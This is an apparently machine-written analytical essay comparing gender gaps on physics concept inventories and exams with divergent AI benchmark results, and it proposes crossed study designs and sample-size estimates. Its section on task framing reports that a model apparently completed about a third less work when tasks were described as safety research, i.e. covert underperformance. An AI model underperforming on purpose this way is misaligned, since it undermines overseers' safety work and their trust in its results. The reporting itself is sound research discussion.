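That is about a third of the exam gap. Figures that Henderson and colleagues collected from research on mathematics anxiety lead to a similar estimate. Girls are more anxious than boys by 0.28 standard deviations, and anxiety correlates with performance at −0.27, so anxiety could produce a gap of about 0.08 standard deviations (0.28 × 0.27).

Anxiety seems to matter more in the physics courses for bioscience students at Pittsburgh. Malespina and colleagues found that women were about 0.8 standard deviations more anxious than men. In the first-semester course, men scored 5 points higher on the midterms and 4 points higher on the final. When the researchers took anxiety into account, about two-thirds of the link between gender and exam scores disappeared, and the remainder was not statistically significant.

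But the anxiety measure averaged two surveys, one from the first week of the course and one from the last. By the last week, students had taken three midterms, and a poor result can make a student anxious. The first-week survey alone did not predict exam scores. One of the survey's four items also asks whether students think during a physics test about how poorly they are doing, and students who are doing poorly have good reason to agree.

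The second-semester results fit less well with anxiety as the main cause. Women were again 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations more anxious than men, but the exam gap was only 0.09 on the midterms and 0.03 on the final. With about 200 students, the study could have missed a gap of 0.25, so these results don't rule anxiety out. Malespina and colleagues suggest preparation as one reason the semesters differed, since more of the men had taken advanced high school physics, which mostly covers the mechanics taught in the first semester.

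Anxiety affects concept inventories too. Burkholder and Salehi attributed to anxiety about 0.06 of the gap on the FMCE before teaching, close to the 0.08 for exams at Minnesota. Because anxiety adds about the same amount to both gaps, it doesn't explain why they differ.

### Stereotype threat and values affirmation

Stereotype threat occurs when people perform worse because they fear that others will see their performance as confirming a negative stereotype. Henderson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which stereotype threat lowered female students' mathematics scores by 0.24 standard deviations, with smaller effects at college than at school.

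Karim and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marchand and Taasoobshirazi tested stereotype threat in high school physics students. All the students got the same four problems. The researchers told one group that males had done better on the test, told another that there had been no gender differences, and told the third nothing about gender. Girls did significantly worse than boys in the first and third groups, but not in the group told there were no differences. The researchers concluded that girls face this threat on a physics test unless someone removes it. But the test consisted of problems to solve, so it resembled a course exam more than a concept inventory. If taking such a test is enough to hold women back, course exams should show a large gap too.

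The best-known attempt to remove the threat was in the introductory mechanics course at Colorado. In *Reducing the Gender Achievement Gap in College Science* (2010), Miyake, Kost-Smith and colleagues randomly assigned 399 students to one of two writing exercises. Students did their 15-minute exercise twice near the start of the course. One group did a neutral exercise. The other did values affirmation, writing about the values most important to them, which should remind people of their worth and make a stereotype less threatening. Madsen and colleagues report that values affirmation eliminated the gap on the FMCE, reduced it on exams, and raised women's typical grade from a C to a B.

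Such a large effect from half an hour of writing needed a second test, so Kost-Smith, Pollock and colleagues repeated the exercise in a later semester of the same course, with the same instructor. They saw a similar pattern in exams and grades but not on the FMCE. There, women who had done the neutral exercise outscored both the men who had done it and the women who had written about their values, so the neutral group had no gap favoring men for the values exercise to close.

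At North Dakota State University, too few women took part for researchers to compare them with men. Students who wrote about their values learned more in the second semester, by one inventory measure. In the first semester they did not, and their grades were lower than other students'. In *Values Affirmation Replication at the University of Illinois*, Stelzer and Gutmann report that they carefully repeated the exercise in two physics courses and could not reproduce the benefit.

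FORRT's *Reducing the Gender Achievement Gap in College Science*, an entry in a database of replications, also lists Serra-Garcia and colleagues' 2020 re-analysis of the original data. They found that the gap had narrowed because men who wrote about their values did worse, and that the exercise had not improved women's scores. They also tried more than 1,500 reasonable ways of analysing the data, and fewer than a quarter gave a significant effect on the gap.

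Madsen and colleagues looked for signs of stereotype threat across many published courses. Inventory gaps were no larger where students had to state their gender on the test, and classes with more women did not have significantly smaller gaps. The second result is weak evidence because it rests on about ten institutions and none of the classes was more than 55% women. With so few institutions, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be significant, and the correlation between the share of women and the gap before teaching was about 0.4.

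Stereotype threat may therefore lower some women's physics scores. But to explain the physics finding, it would have to lower scores more on inventories than on exams, and the evidence for an effect is weaker for inventories.

### Answering as oneself or as a scientist

One difference in conditions could produce a gap in the observed direction. On an exam, students know they should give the physicist's answer. On an ungraded inventory, some may give the answer they personally believe. McCaskey, Dancy and Elby asked students taking the FCI before a course to mark both. Women marked two different answers on 8.1 questions on average, and men on 4.6.

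Most of these differences did not affect the score, since a student can replace one wrong answer with another. Madsen and colleagues report that women's average differed by about 3 points between the two sets of answers, and men's by about 1. If women always answered the inventory as themselves and men as scientists, this would explain about 3 points of a 12- or 13-point gap. If both groups answered as themselves, it would explain about 2. The study was small, so these figures are uncertain.

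### The same students under two sets of conditions

The Arkansas electricity course provides the strongest evidence against testing conditions as the main explanation. Students took its exams in large lecture theatres for about 70% of the grade, and its quizzes on computers in the laboratory for 5%. Men led by 3 points on conceptual questions in both the exams and the quizzes.

After correcting for luck, both effect sizes are about 0.26. The correction matters more for the exams because they had fewer conceptual questions. The difference between the two effect sizes has a margin of error of roughly 0.16, so a widening of 0.23 or more, like the one Webb and Paul found, would probably have been visible. But the two settings used different questions, and quiz questions that were unusually hard for women could have hidden an effect of the stakes.

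The groups also tied on the calculations in the same exams, which is further evidence against this view. As Henderson and colleagues argue, anxiety or stereotype threat should have affected both kinds of question, and mathematics anxiety should, if anything, lower scores more on the calculations.

Their argument shows that anxiety did not create the difference between the two kinds of question, but anxiety could still have had an effect. For example, women may have been better prepared for the calculations than men and lost that advantage through anxiety, which would also produce a tie.

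### How course grades combine the scores

An instructor can make a gap in grades appear or vanish without changing anyone's answers. At Colorado, men led by 4.5 points on exams, and women led by 4.5 points on homework and participation. If exams make up a share w of the grade and homework and participation make up the rest, then

men's lead in the grade = w × 4.5 − (1 − w) × 4.5

With exams at 70% of the grade, men lead by 1.8 points. At 50% there is no gap, and at 40% women lead by 0.9. The weight at which the gap vanishes is

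exam weight = women's lead on other work / (men's lead on exams + women's lead on other work)

The next table applies this formula to three sets of courses. The Minnesota figures are in standard deviations, so using them in the formula requires assuming that exam and laboratory scores are equally spread out. The 4.6 points for Pittsburgh is the average of the midterm and final exam gaps, weighted as the exams were in the course.

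| Courses | Men's lead on exams | Women's lead on other work | Exam weight that gives equal grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, Colorado | 4.5 points | 4.5 points (homework and participation) | 50% |
| Introductory science and engineering, Minnesota | 0.24 | 0.12 (laboratory work) | 33% |
| First-semester physics for bioscience, Pittsburgh | 4.6 points | 1 point (homework) | 18% |

Changing how much exams count could plausibly remove the grade gap at Colorado. At Pittsburgh, exams counted for 65% of the grade, and few instructors would cut that to 18%. In introductory biology at Minnesota, the existing weights reversed the gap, with women 0.08 standard deviations behind on exams but 0.07 ahead in the final grade.

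Changing how exams count does not always narrow the gap. *Reducing the weight of low exam scores may raise average grades* cites earlier work in which giving exams less weight would have eliminated the grade gap between men and women. But the grading scheme it examines gives less weight only to a student's low exam scores, and this raised average grades without any apparent effect on the gaps. A likely reason is that a student of either sex can have one bad exam. Moving credit from exams to homework, by contrast, favours whichever group does better on homework.

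Counting homework changes what the grade measures. At Pittsburgh, high school grades predicted homework scores, but anxiety and mathematics test scores did not. Henderson and colleagues left homework out of their analysis because students often did it together. Women's higher homework scores may reflect steadier work, which is worth rewarding, but the scores are poor evidence of what each student understands.

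Weighting explains why men and women can get equal grades despite unequal exam scores. It can't explain why the gap is larger on an inventory than on an exam, because neither score includes homework.

### Computing, tools and software for AI models

An AI model's score also depends on conditions that the evaluator chooses, such as how much computing the model may use on each problem. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, within the test's spending limit. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%.

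More computing usually raises every model's score, but it can change the gap as well. Suppose that each model may try a task five times and succeeds if any attempt passes an automatic check. If p is its chance of success on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

Giving two models the same number of extra attempts can shrink or widen the gap between them, depending on how difficult the tasks are. On easy tasks, models that succeed 40% and 50% of the time on one attempt would reach 92% and 97% with five attempts, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 5. On hard tasks, models that start at 4% and 6% would reach 18% and 27%, so a gap of 2 points grows to 8.

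Settings that differ between models can change a gap more directly, as GPT-5.2's reasoning mode did on the relative motion inventory.

Access to tools is another such condition. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools, and OpenAI reported 34.5% for GPT-5.2. When the models could search the web and run code, they scored 45.8% and 45.5%, so Gemini's lead shrank from 3 points to 0.3. However, each company ran its own tests with its own tools, so the change may reflect the quality of the search software as much as the models.

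The same problem affects agents, which need software to pass them files, run their commands and decide when to stop. On Agents' Last Exam, the choice of software changed GPT-5.5's score by more than its lead over Fable 5. An evaluator who gives both models the same software may favour the one trained with similar software. If each model uses its own developer's software, the result describes the whole product, which is what a customer buys, but the evaluator can no longer separate the model's contribution from the software's.

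### Automatic and expert grading

A lenient marker raises scores but doesn't necessarily change the gap between groups. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge passed far too many freelance projects, but its figure for the gap between two models was close to the human graders' figure. The judge put Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5 by 0.9 points, and the human graders put it ahead by 2.1.

The gap does change if one model makes more of the mistakes that the marker overlooks. For example, a model trained to pass automatic tests might produce more of the working but untidy code that METR's reviewers rejected.

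Grading may contribute to the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If Fable 5.2 draws clearer charts, Epoch's hand grading would give it credit that most benchmarks would not. The gap would then reflect both the scoring method and a real difference in skill, so for models these two explanations can both be true.

### When people use the model

Benchmarks usually test a model alone, but much of its use involves a person who decides what to ask and what to do with the answer. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial of this situation. The researchers gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public and asked which conditions might be responsible and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while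 a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. People often left out necessary details, and when a model suggested the right condition, they did not always adopt it.

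Having people use the models lowered the results for all three and probably narrowed the gaps between them. On the choice of action, GPT-4o alone scored 64.7% and Llama 3 alone scored 48.8%. Participants using either model did no better than the control group, which suggests that most of the 16-point lead disappeared. But comparing each group with the control group doesn't directly test the difference between the two models.

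All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Two models that differ in that skill could get the same score on a medical exam but differ in how much they help a patient. A benchmark that supplies every relevant fact in the question would not reveal this difference.

### How the assignment describes the work

Even the stated purpose of a task can change a score. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, compares results on matched coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the assignment described the work as research on making AI more capable, and about 10% when it described the work as safety research.

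The design resembles that of the stereotype threat experiments, since only the description was meant to differ. The model completed over a third less of the work, which is a considerable drop, but the similar design is no reason to think that anything like anxiety caused it.

The framing had essentially no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, so it changed the gap between the two models as well as Astra's score. A third model that completed 13% of the items under either framing would trail Astra by 3 points under one and lead by 3 under the other.

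OpenAI's finding concerns safety research, and nobody has shown that a change of description would raise GPT-6.2 Astra's score on Epoch's work tasks.

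## How to decide between the explanations

Anyone who uses the physics finding to explain a divergence between AI models relies on three premises:

1. The divergence is real, meaning that the gap differs between the two tests by more than chance would produce.
2. Researchers know what causes the divergence among students.
3. The same cause operates in AI models.

The divergence among students is real: in both Arkansas and Minnesota, the gap on the inventory differs from the gap on the exam by many standard errors. The evidence for models is weaker. Hong found a clear lead for Fable 5.2 over GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's work, but the comparison probably covered only about a dozen tasks.

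Researchers do not yet know what causes the gap among students, though better studies could settle it. In the Arkansas electricity course, Henderson and colleagues could explain almost none of the gap on the CSEM. They explained more of the FCI gap, but partly by treating a pretest score as a measure of preparation. Weissman objects that other lasting differences between students would produce the same figures.

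The weakest premise is that the gap has the same cause in models as in students, because no study of students could establish it. Even a cause with the same name may work differently: preparation means a year of physics lessons for a student, but for a model it may mean that the answers were in its training data. Studies of physics students can suggest which causes to look for and how to separate them, but finding out which ones apply to models requires experiments on models.

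### Limits of the comparison

Physicists can study thousands of students, but there are few independent families of AI models. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 models from only six families. Models in one family share much of their training data and design, so testing another one adds little new information. A standard formula estimates how many independent models a sample is worth:

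effective number = number of models / (1 + (models per family − 1) × correlation within families)

With 23 models, just under four per family, and a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), this gives

23 / (1 + 2.83 × 0.8) ≈ 7

The number of models therefore greatly overstates the support for a general claim, such as the claim that Anthropic's models do better at real work than their benchmark scores suggest. Comparing two particular models avoids this problem because it requires a large sample of tasks rather than models.

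Developers can also train a model towards a test. Ulurmak and Kurban relate this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A physics course can similarly favour the topics on a test. *Comparing large lecture mechanics curricula using the Force Concept Inventory* (Caballero, Greco and colleagues, 2011) reports on more than 5,000 students at the Georgia Institute of Technology who took one of two versions of a mechanics course. Students in the traditional version scored higher on the FCI than those in the newer version, Matter & Interactions, even after the researchers allowed for pretest scores and earlier grades. The traditional version spent a larger share of its lectures and homework on the FCI's topics.

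An explanation that is correct for one pair of models may not apply to their successors. A university takes years to change a curriculum, but an AI company can release a new version within weeks. Fable gained 17 points on Epoch's tasks between October and November.

Finally, the pattern is often reversed for AI models. Men and women in Arkansas differed on the concept test and tied on the calculations, whereas Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the benchmark index and differed on Epoch's work. We could restore the match by pairing the concept inventory with realistic work, since both can expose someone who has only memorised procedures. But if we choose the pairing after seeing the results, the analogy will fit either pattern, so the fit isn't evidence for a particular cause.

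### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different ways to remove the divergence. In the next table, the divergence "disappears" when the gaps on the two tests become equal, regardless of which gap changes.

| Explanation | Prediction for students | Prediction for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair or faulty questions | The divergence disappears when researchers correct or replace the questions | It disappears when experts correct the questions, stored answers and grading rules |
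| Different abilities | It survives new questions, equal preparation and equal conditions | It survives new tasks, equal training and equal conditions |
| Earlier preparation | It disappears on material that is new to everyone, or after equal teaching | It disappears on unpublished tasks, or after equal training |
| Testing conditions and scoring | It disappears when stakes, time limits and marking are the same | It disappears when tools, computing and grading are the same |

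If there are several causes, each change will remove only part of the divergence. Changing the questions can also have mixed effects that a total score hides. *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants* (2013) describes what happened when researchers rewrote the settings of FCI questions. Men improved and women did worse on some questions, and the reverse happened on others.

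Ability and preparation are the hardest explanations to separate. If a company's training taught its model a general skill, the model will also do better on new tasks, so a gap on new tasks could come from either. Training both models on the same material would distinguish the two explanations, but outsiders cannot redo the training of Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. They could try it with two models whose weights are public and test whether the gap remains.

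### A crossed study of two models

In a crossed study, every model attempts every task under every set of conditions, so no model gets easier tasks or better tools. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains this design for studies in which language models rate language learners' answers. Each model rates every answer more than once under each of several prompts. Researchers can then estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from the answers, the prompts, the models and their combinations.

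The same method works when the models are being tested. Each score is a sum of parts:

score = average + model + task + conditions + (model × task) + (model × conditions) + other combinations + luck

The "model" part is one model's overall advantage, and the "conditions" part is how much easier one set of conditions is for all models. The "model × task" part is how much better some tasks suit one model. The divergence is the "model × conditions" part, or how much one model's lead changes when the conditions change.

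Take an assignment in which a tenant wants to know whether a lease allows subletting. Researchers could vary five things about it:

- **Question type:** the model answers a question about one clause, or reads the whole lease and advises the tenant.
- **Novelty:** the lease and the question have been public for years, or experts have just written them.
- **Answer format:** the model picks one of four conclusions, or writes a memo.
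- **Grading:** a program compares the conclusion with a stored answer, or a lawyer judges the work without knowing which model produced it.
- **Tools:** the model works from the text alone, or can also search the law and run software.

Before the study starts, experts would correct the questions and grading rules, and the researchers would record whether the corrections changed either gap. The assignments should come from many fields. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had similar overall scores but opposite strengths in mathematics and software engineering, so a study limited to one field could easily find a divergence that does not exist elsewhere.

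Five features with two versions each give 32 combinations. Researchers can vary most of the features within a single assignment, but the same assignment cannot be both old and new. The best solution is to write all the assignments together, publish a random half, and wait for models trained after that date. Any extra advantage on the published half must come from publication or chance, because the two halves were equally difficult on average.

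Giving both models the same tools can also be unfair if one was trained with similar software. The researchers could test both models with a shared set of tools, then again with each developer's own. They should also report how they accessed each model. Results from the API, the connection programmers use, may not hold for the chatbot most people use, as the title of *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) indicates.

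Comparing more models also raises the chance of a false alarm. Six models make 15 pairs, and if 15 independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) therefore analyses all the models together and tries the method on six models and 1,497 questions.

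### A worked partition of a 17-point gap

Suppose models A and B tie on a published benchmark, but A leads by 17 points on real work. Experts have corrected the errors in both sets of tasks, and the differences between the models' scores stayed the same, so faulty questions don't explain any of the 17 points. Researchers then alter the real-work tasks one change at a time until they match the benchmark, recording how many points of A's lead each change removes.

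They first make the changes in the order of the table, from top to bottom, and then repeat the study from bottom to top.

| Change | Points removed, top to bottom | Points removed, bottom to top | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grading becomes automatic | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The models lose their tools | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A written answer becomes a multiple-choice answer | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| New tasks become published tasks | 3 | 3 | 3 |
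| Whole jobs become short questions | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Total | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Changing the grading removes 4 points from the gap if it comes first and none if it comes last. By the last step, each answer is a choice among four options, which an expert and a program mark the same way. The 4 points appear only when a model writes a full answer and an expert judges its quality. Changing either the format or the grading is enough to remove them, so whichever change comes first removes them.

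Tools and question type also share an effect, because three points of the gap appear only when the models have both a whole job to do and tools to do it with. Question type therefore accounts for either 24% or 41% of the gap, depending on which of the two is counted first. The order mattered in the same way when Henderson and colleagues divided up the FCI gap.

Averaging the two orders splits each shared effect equally and hides it, so reporting the shared effects separately is more informative. In this example, 10 points come from changes acting alone, 4 from format and grading together, and 3 from question type and tools together. Someone deciding which model to buy would learn that better tools matter for long jobs but hardly at all for quick questions.

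If the researchers use the averages, the type of question contributes 5.5 points, which fits a difference in ability. Novelty contributes 3 points, which fits a difference in preparation. Format, grading and tools contribute the other 8.5, which fits differences in testing conditions and scoring. But these labels require judgement. For example, a client who needs a readable memo would see better writing as evidence of skill, although the table lists the written answer as a testing condition.

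### How many tasks the study needs

A partition is useful only if the study can measure each step to within a few points. Most benchmark papers do not report how precise their results are. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The number of tasks needed to detect a difference between two models is roughly

number of tasks = 7.84 × (s / difference)²

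Here s is the standard deviation of one model's lead from task to task. The factor of 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If experts score each task from 0 to 100 and the lead varies with a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes

7.84 × (25 / 5)² ≈ 196 tasks

Epoch's October round had 11 tasks. With the same spread, detecting even a 17-point difference takes about 17 tasks. GDPx and the Remote Labor Index each have more than 200 tasks, but they score most models as pass or fail on each task, which makes the lead vary much more.

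Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a way to estimate s for pass-or-fail tasks. The method treats the questions on a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set. Suppose that each model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, and that the two models' chances correlate at 0.5. If each model attempts every task K times, then

s² = 1/12 + (1/6 + 1/6) / K

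The 1/12 reflects how much the lead really varies from task to task, and the rest is luck on individual attempts. With one attempt per task, s is about 65 points, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,300 tasks. With ten attempts it takes about 370, and with unlimited attempts about 260. Miller uses 1/9 instead of 1/12, which appears to be an arithmetic slip, since the variances in that example add up to 1/12. Using 1/9 would raise the number of tasks to about 1,400, 450 and 350.

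Repeated attempts therefore help only up to a point. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the same two sources of variation: tasks differ in difficulty, and an agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), it takes about nine complete runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Those figures cover only luck between runs on a fixed set of tasks. Running Epoch's 11 tasks 36 times would show precisely which model does better on those 11, but little about how the models would do on other work.

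Researchers can easily underestimate how much data a study needs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a design with 144 tasks, an average of two starting points per task, and three runs under each condition. An earlier draft gave 4 to 5 points as the smallest difference this design could detect, but the corrected figure is 8 to 10 points. Reliable conclusions about a 5-point margin would need about 1,500 effectively independent pairs of results.

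Tasks also have to be reasonably independent of one another. Miller shows that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the true standard error is three times as large as the one calculated as if every question were independent. A work assignment graded on 20 rubric items likewise counts as one task, because a model that misreads the assignment may miss most of the items together.

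In the crossed study, a change in the lead is much harder to detect between published and new tasks than between graders. The leads on published and new tasks come from different tasks, so their errors combine. Detecting a 5-point change between them takes twice as many tasks in each set as detecting a 5-point lead on one set, or about 730 per set with ten attempts at each task. The expert and the program can mark the same work, so luck in producing that work cancels out when their marks are compared.

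These numbers depend on the assumed spread, so a pilot should measure it first. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) can help, because it comes with a public set of scores on individual questions for 53 models and 56 benchmarks. But most of those benchmarks may be a poor basis for estimating how much a lead varies between long assignments, so researchers would have to measure that separately.

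### A matching study of students

A student version would use a conceptual test and a calculation test on the same topics. A randomly chosen half of the students would take the conceptual test for credit and the calculation test as practice, and the other half would do the reverse. Everyone would have the same amount of credit at risk.

This arrangement also requires fewer students. Suppose that 23% of the class are women, as in Arkansas, and that raising the stakes changes men's lead by 0.2 standard deviations. If each student took only one test, the study would need about 4,400 students for an 80% chance of detecting that change. If each student takes both tests and the scores correlate at 0.5, about 1,100 are enough, because much of the difference in ability between students cancels out. A single large university could recruit that many over several semesters.

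The researchers could vary other features within the same tests. Some questions would appear in both multiple-choice and written form, and markers would not see students' names. The conceptual test would include the original inventory questions and corrected versions of those that looked unfair. One unit of the course would cover physics that high schools do not teach. If men's advantage comes from having studied the material before, it should be smaller in that unit, though general habits from earlier physics classes could still help them.

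To measure preparation, the study should collect high school transcripts and scores from earlier college courses in physics and mathematics, in addition to a pretest. Henderson and colleagues' two samples in electricity and magnetism show why college mathematics matters. In Arkansas, students could take the second calculus course at the same time as the physics course, while the eastern university required it beforehand. The pretest explained far more of the gap at the eastern university, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that some of the preparation came from college courses outside physics.

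Unlike a pretest, a short lesson could measure how quickly students relearn physics they have forgotten. Researchers would test students on a topic, teach it for half an hour, and test them again. At least one measure of preparation should require written solutions, because otherwise researchers could mistake an advantage on multiple-choice inventories for better preparation.

None of this would fully answer Weissman's objection, because the researchers cannot randomly assign students' upbringing. But they could randomly offer some students a preparatory course. If the course raised scores equally for men and women who started with the same knowledge, and closing the difference in starting knowledge also closed the inventory gap, that would be much stronger evidence that preparation explains the gap than another regression would be.

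### Which test to believe

Even if researchers established exactly why an inventory and an exam give different results, an instructor would still have to decide which result matters. The usual way to decide is by predictive validity, the degree to which a test score predicts a later outcome that people care about. For students, that outcome might be performance in the next physics course or at work. For a model, it might be how much time it saves or how many of its mistakes reach a client.

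A test can predict individual results fairly well and still misstate the gap between groups. Suppose men lead by 0.4 standard deviations on an inventory, and its scores correlate at 0.5 with grades in the next course. If the inventory predicts equally well for both groups, men should lead in the next course by

0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations

If men and women instead do equally well later, the inventory has underestimated how well women would do, even though students who score higher on it still tend to get better grades. So a study of predictive validity should check the later gap between men and women as well as the correlation between scores and grades.

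#### Evidence from later physics courses

Inventory scores from before a course predict exam scores at the end of it. Salehi and colleagues found that pretest scores, combined with mathematics scores from admission tests, predicted exam scores almost equally well at two universities whose students arrived with quite different averages. But the predictions are too weak for decisions about individuals. Madsen and colleagues advise against using concept inventories to place students in courses, citing a study in which some students with very low pretest scores earned an A.

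Inventory scores from the end of one course can also help predict inventory scores in the next, as mechanics inventory scores did for CSEM scores. This supports the inventory only to a limited extent, because both scores come from the same kind of test.

Some evidence counts against relying on the introductory course grade. *In a physics curriculum only introductory physics course grades show gender differences* (2019) follows physics majors through their degree. Men earned higher grades than women in introductory physics, but differences in later courses were not significant after the researchers controlled for high school grades. When they also controlled for introductory mathematics, introductory physics grades did not predict advanced physics grades for men or women.

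That result makes it less likely that men's early lead reflects a lasting advantage in physics. Introductory physics may still be useful, because students who do well in it often do well in mathematics too, and the analysis attributes what the two share to mathematics. Physics majors are also a selected group, and their course grades combine exams with other work. None of these studies compares how well inventory and exam scores predict performance in later courses, so the evidence does not favour either test. A university that keeps both sets of scores could make that comparison.

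#### Evidence from AI models in use

A benchmark score can be good evidence about how a model would do on similar questions, but *The Benchmarking Epistemology* points out that even this requires assumptions about how the evaluator chose the questions. Predicting how the model would do at work also requires assuming that the work resembles the benchmark questions. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that evaluators rarely check that assumption.

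In one of the more direct checks, Gevers and Daelemans tested whether 23 models' scores on four common-sense benchmarks, and on a repaired version of each, predicted their results on eight other tasks. One of these tasks tested whether a model could follow a character's false beliefs, and another tested whether it could judge if a sequence of physical events was plausible.

The benchmarks predicted those two tasks best and most of the others poorly. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on another task by six places out of 23. Even in the best comparisons, the top three on the benchmark and the top three on the task had only about one model in common. Repairing the questions did not reliably improve the predictions. WinoWhat, a repaired benchmark, had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the false-belief task, compared with 0.88 for the original.

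The benchmarks did contain some useful information. Gevers and Daelemans predicted false-belief scores for a family of models they had left out when fitting their predictions. Predictions from model size and general test scores were worse than guessing the average, but adding common-sense scores explained 48% of the variation. This figure is uncertain because there were only six families.

All eight tasks were also sets of short multiple-choice questions, and some were very small. One had just 31 questions, so a model's score on it has a standard error of up to 9 points, which would make even a strong relationship look weaker. The models were far less capable than current ones. The study is good evidence that common-sense benchmarks do not all measure one general skill, but it provides little evidence about how benchmarks compare with realistic suites.

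*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compares scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with ratings from LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and finds that models that score higher on one often don't score higher on the other. But voters may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, so the ratings are a weak test of how useful a model is.

Realistic suites have had less testing of this kind, although their tasks look more like the work. Hong and colleagues at Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from their suite because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The task result predicted a change in practice, but this is limited evidence, because it was a single task and Epoch both wrote it and used the model.

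In METR's pilot, people worked faster with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6. This result cannot help us choose between benchmarks and realistic suites, because the two would have to predict different outcomes. Fable 5 was the newer model and did better on freelance projects, and any reasonable benchmark would probably have ranked it higher too.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra provide such a case. Epoch's index predicts roughly equal results, Epoch's work tasks predict an advantage for Fable, and Kan and colleagues put Astra ahead on GDPx. A company could randomly assign one of the two models to each staff task, hide the model's name, and record the hours spent and the errors found later. If Fable saved more time on research and design while Astra saved more on chip design and law, each realistic suite would have predicted the better model for its own fields, and the company would have reason to use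 both.
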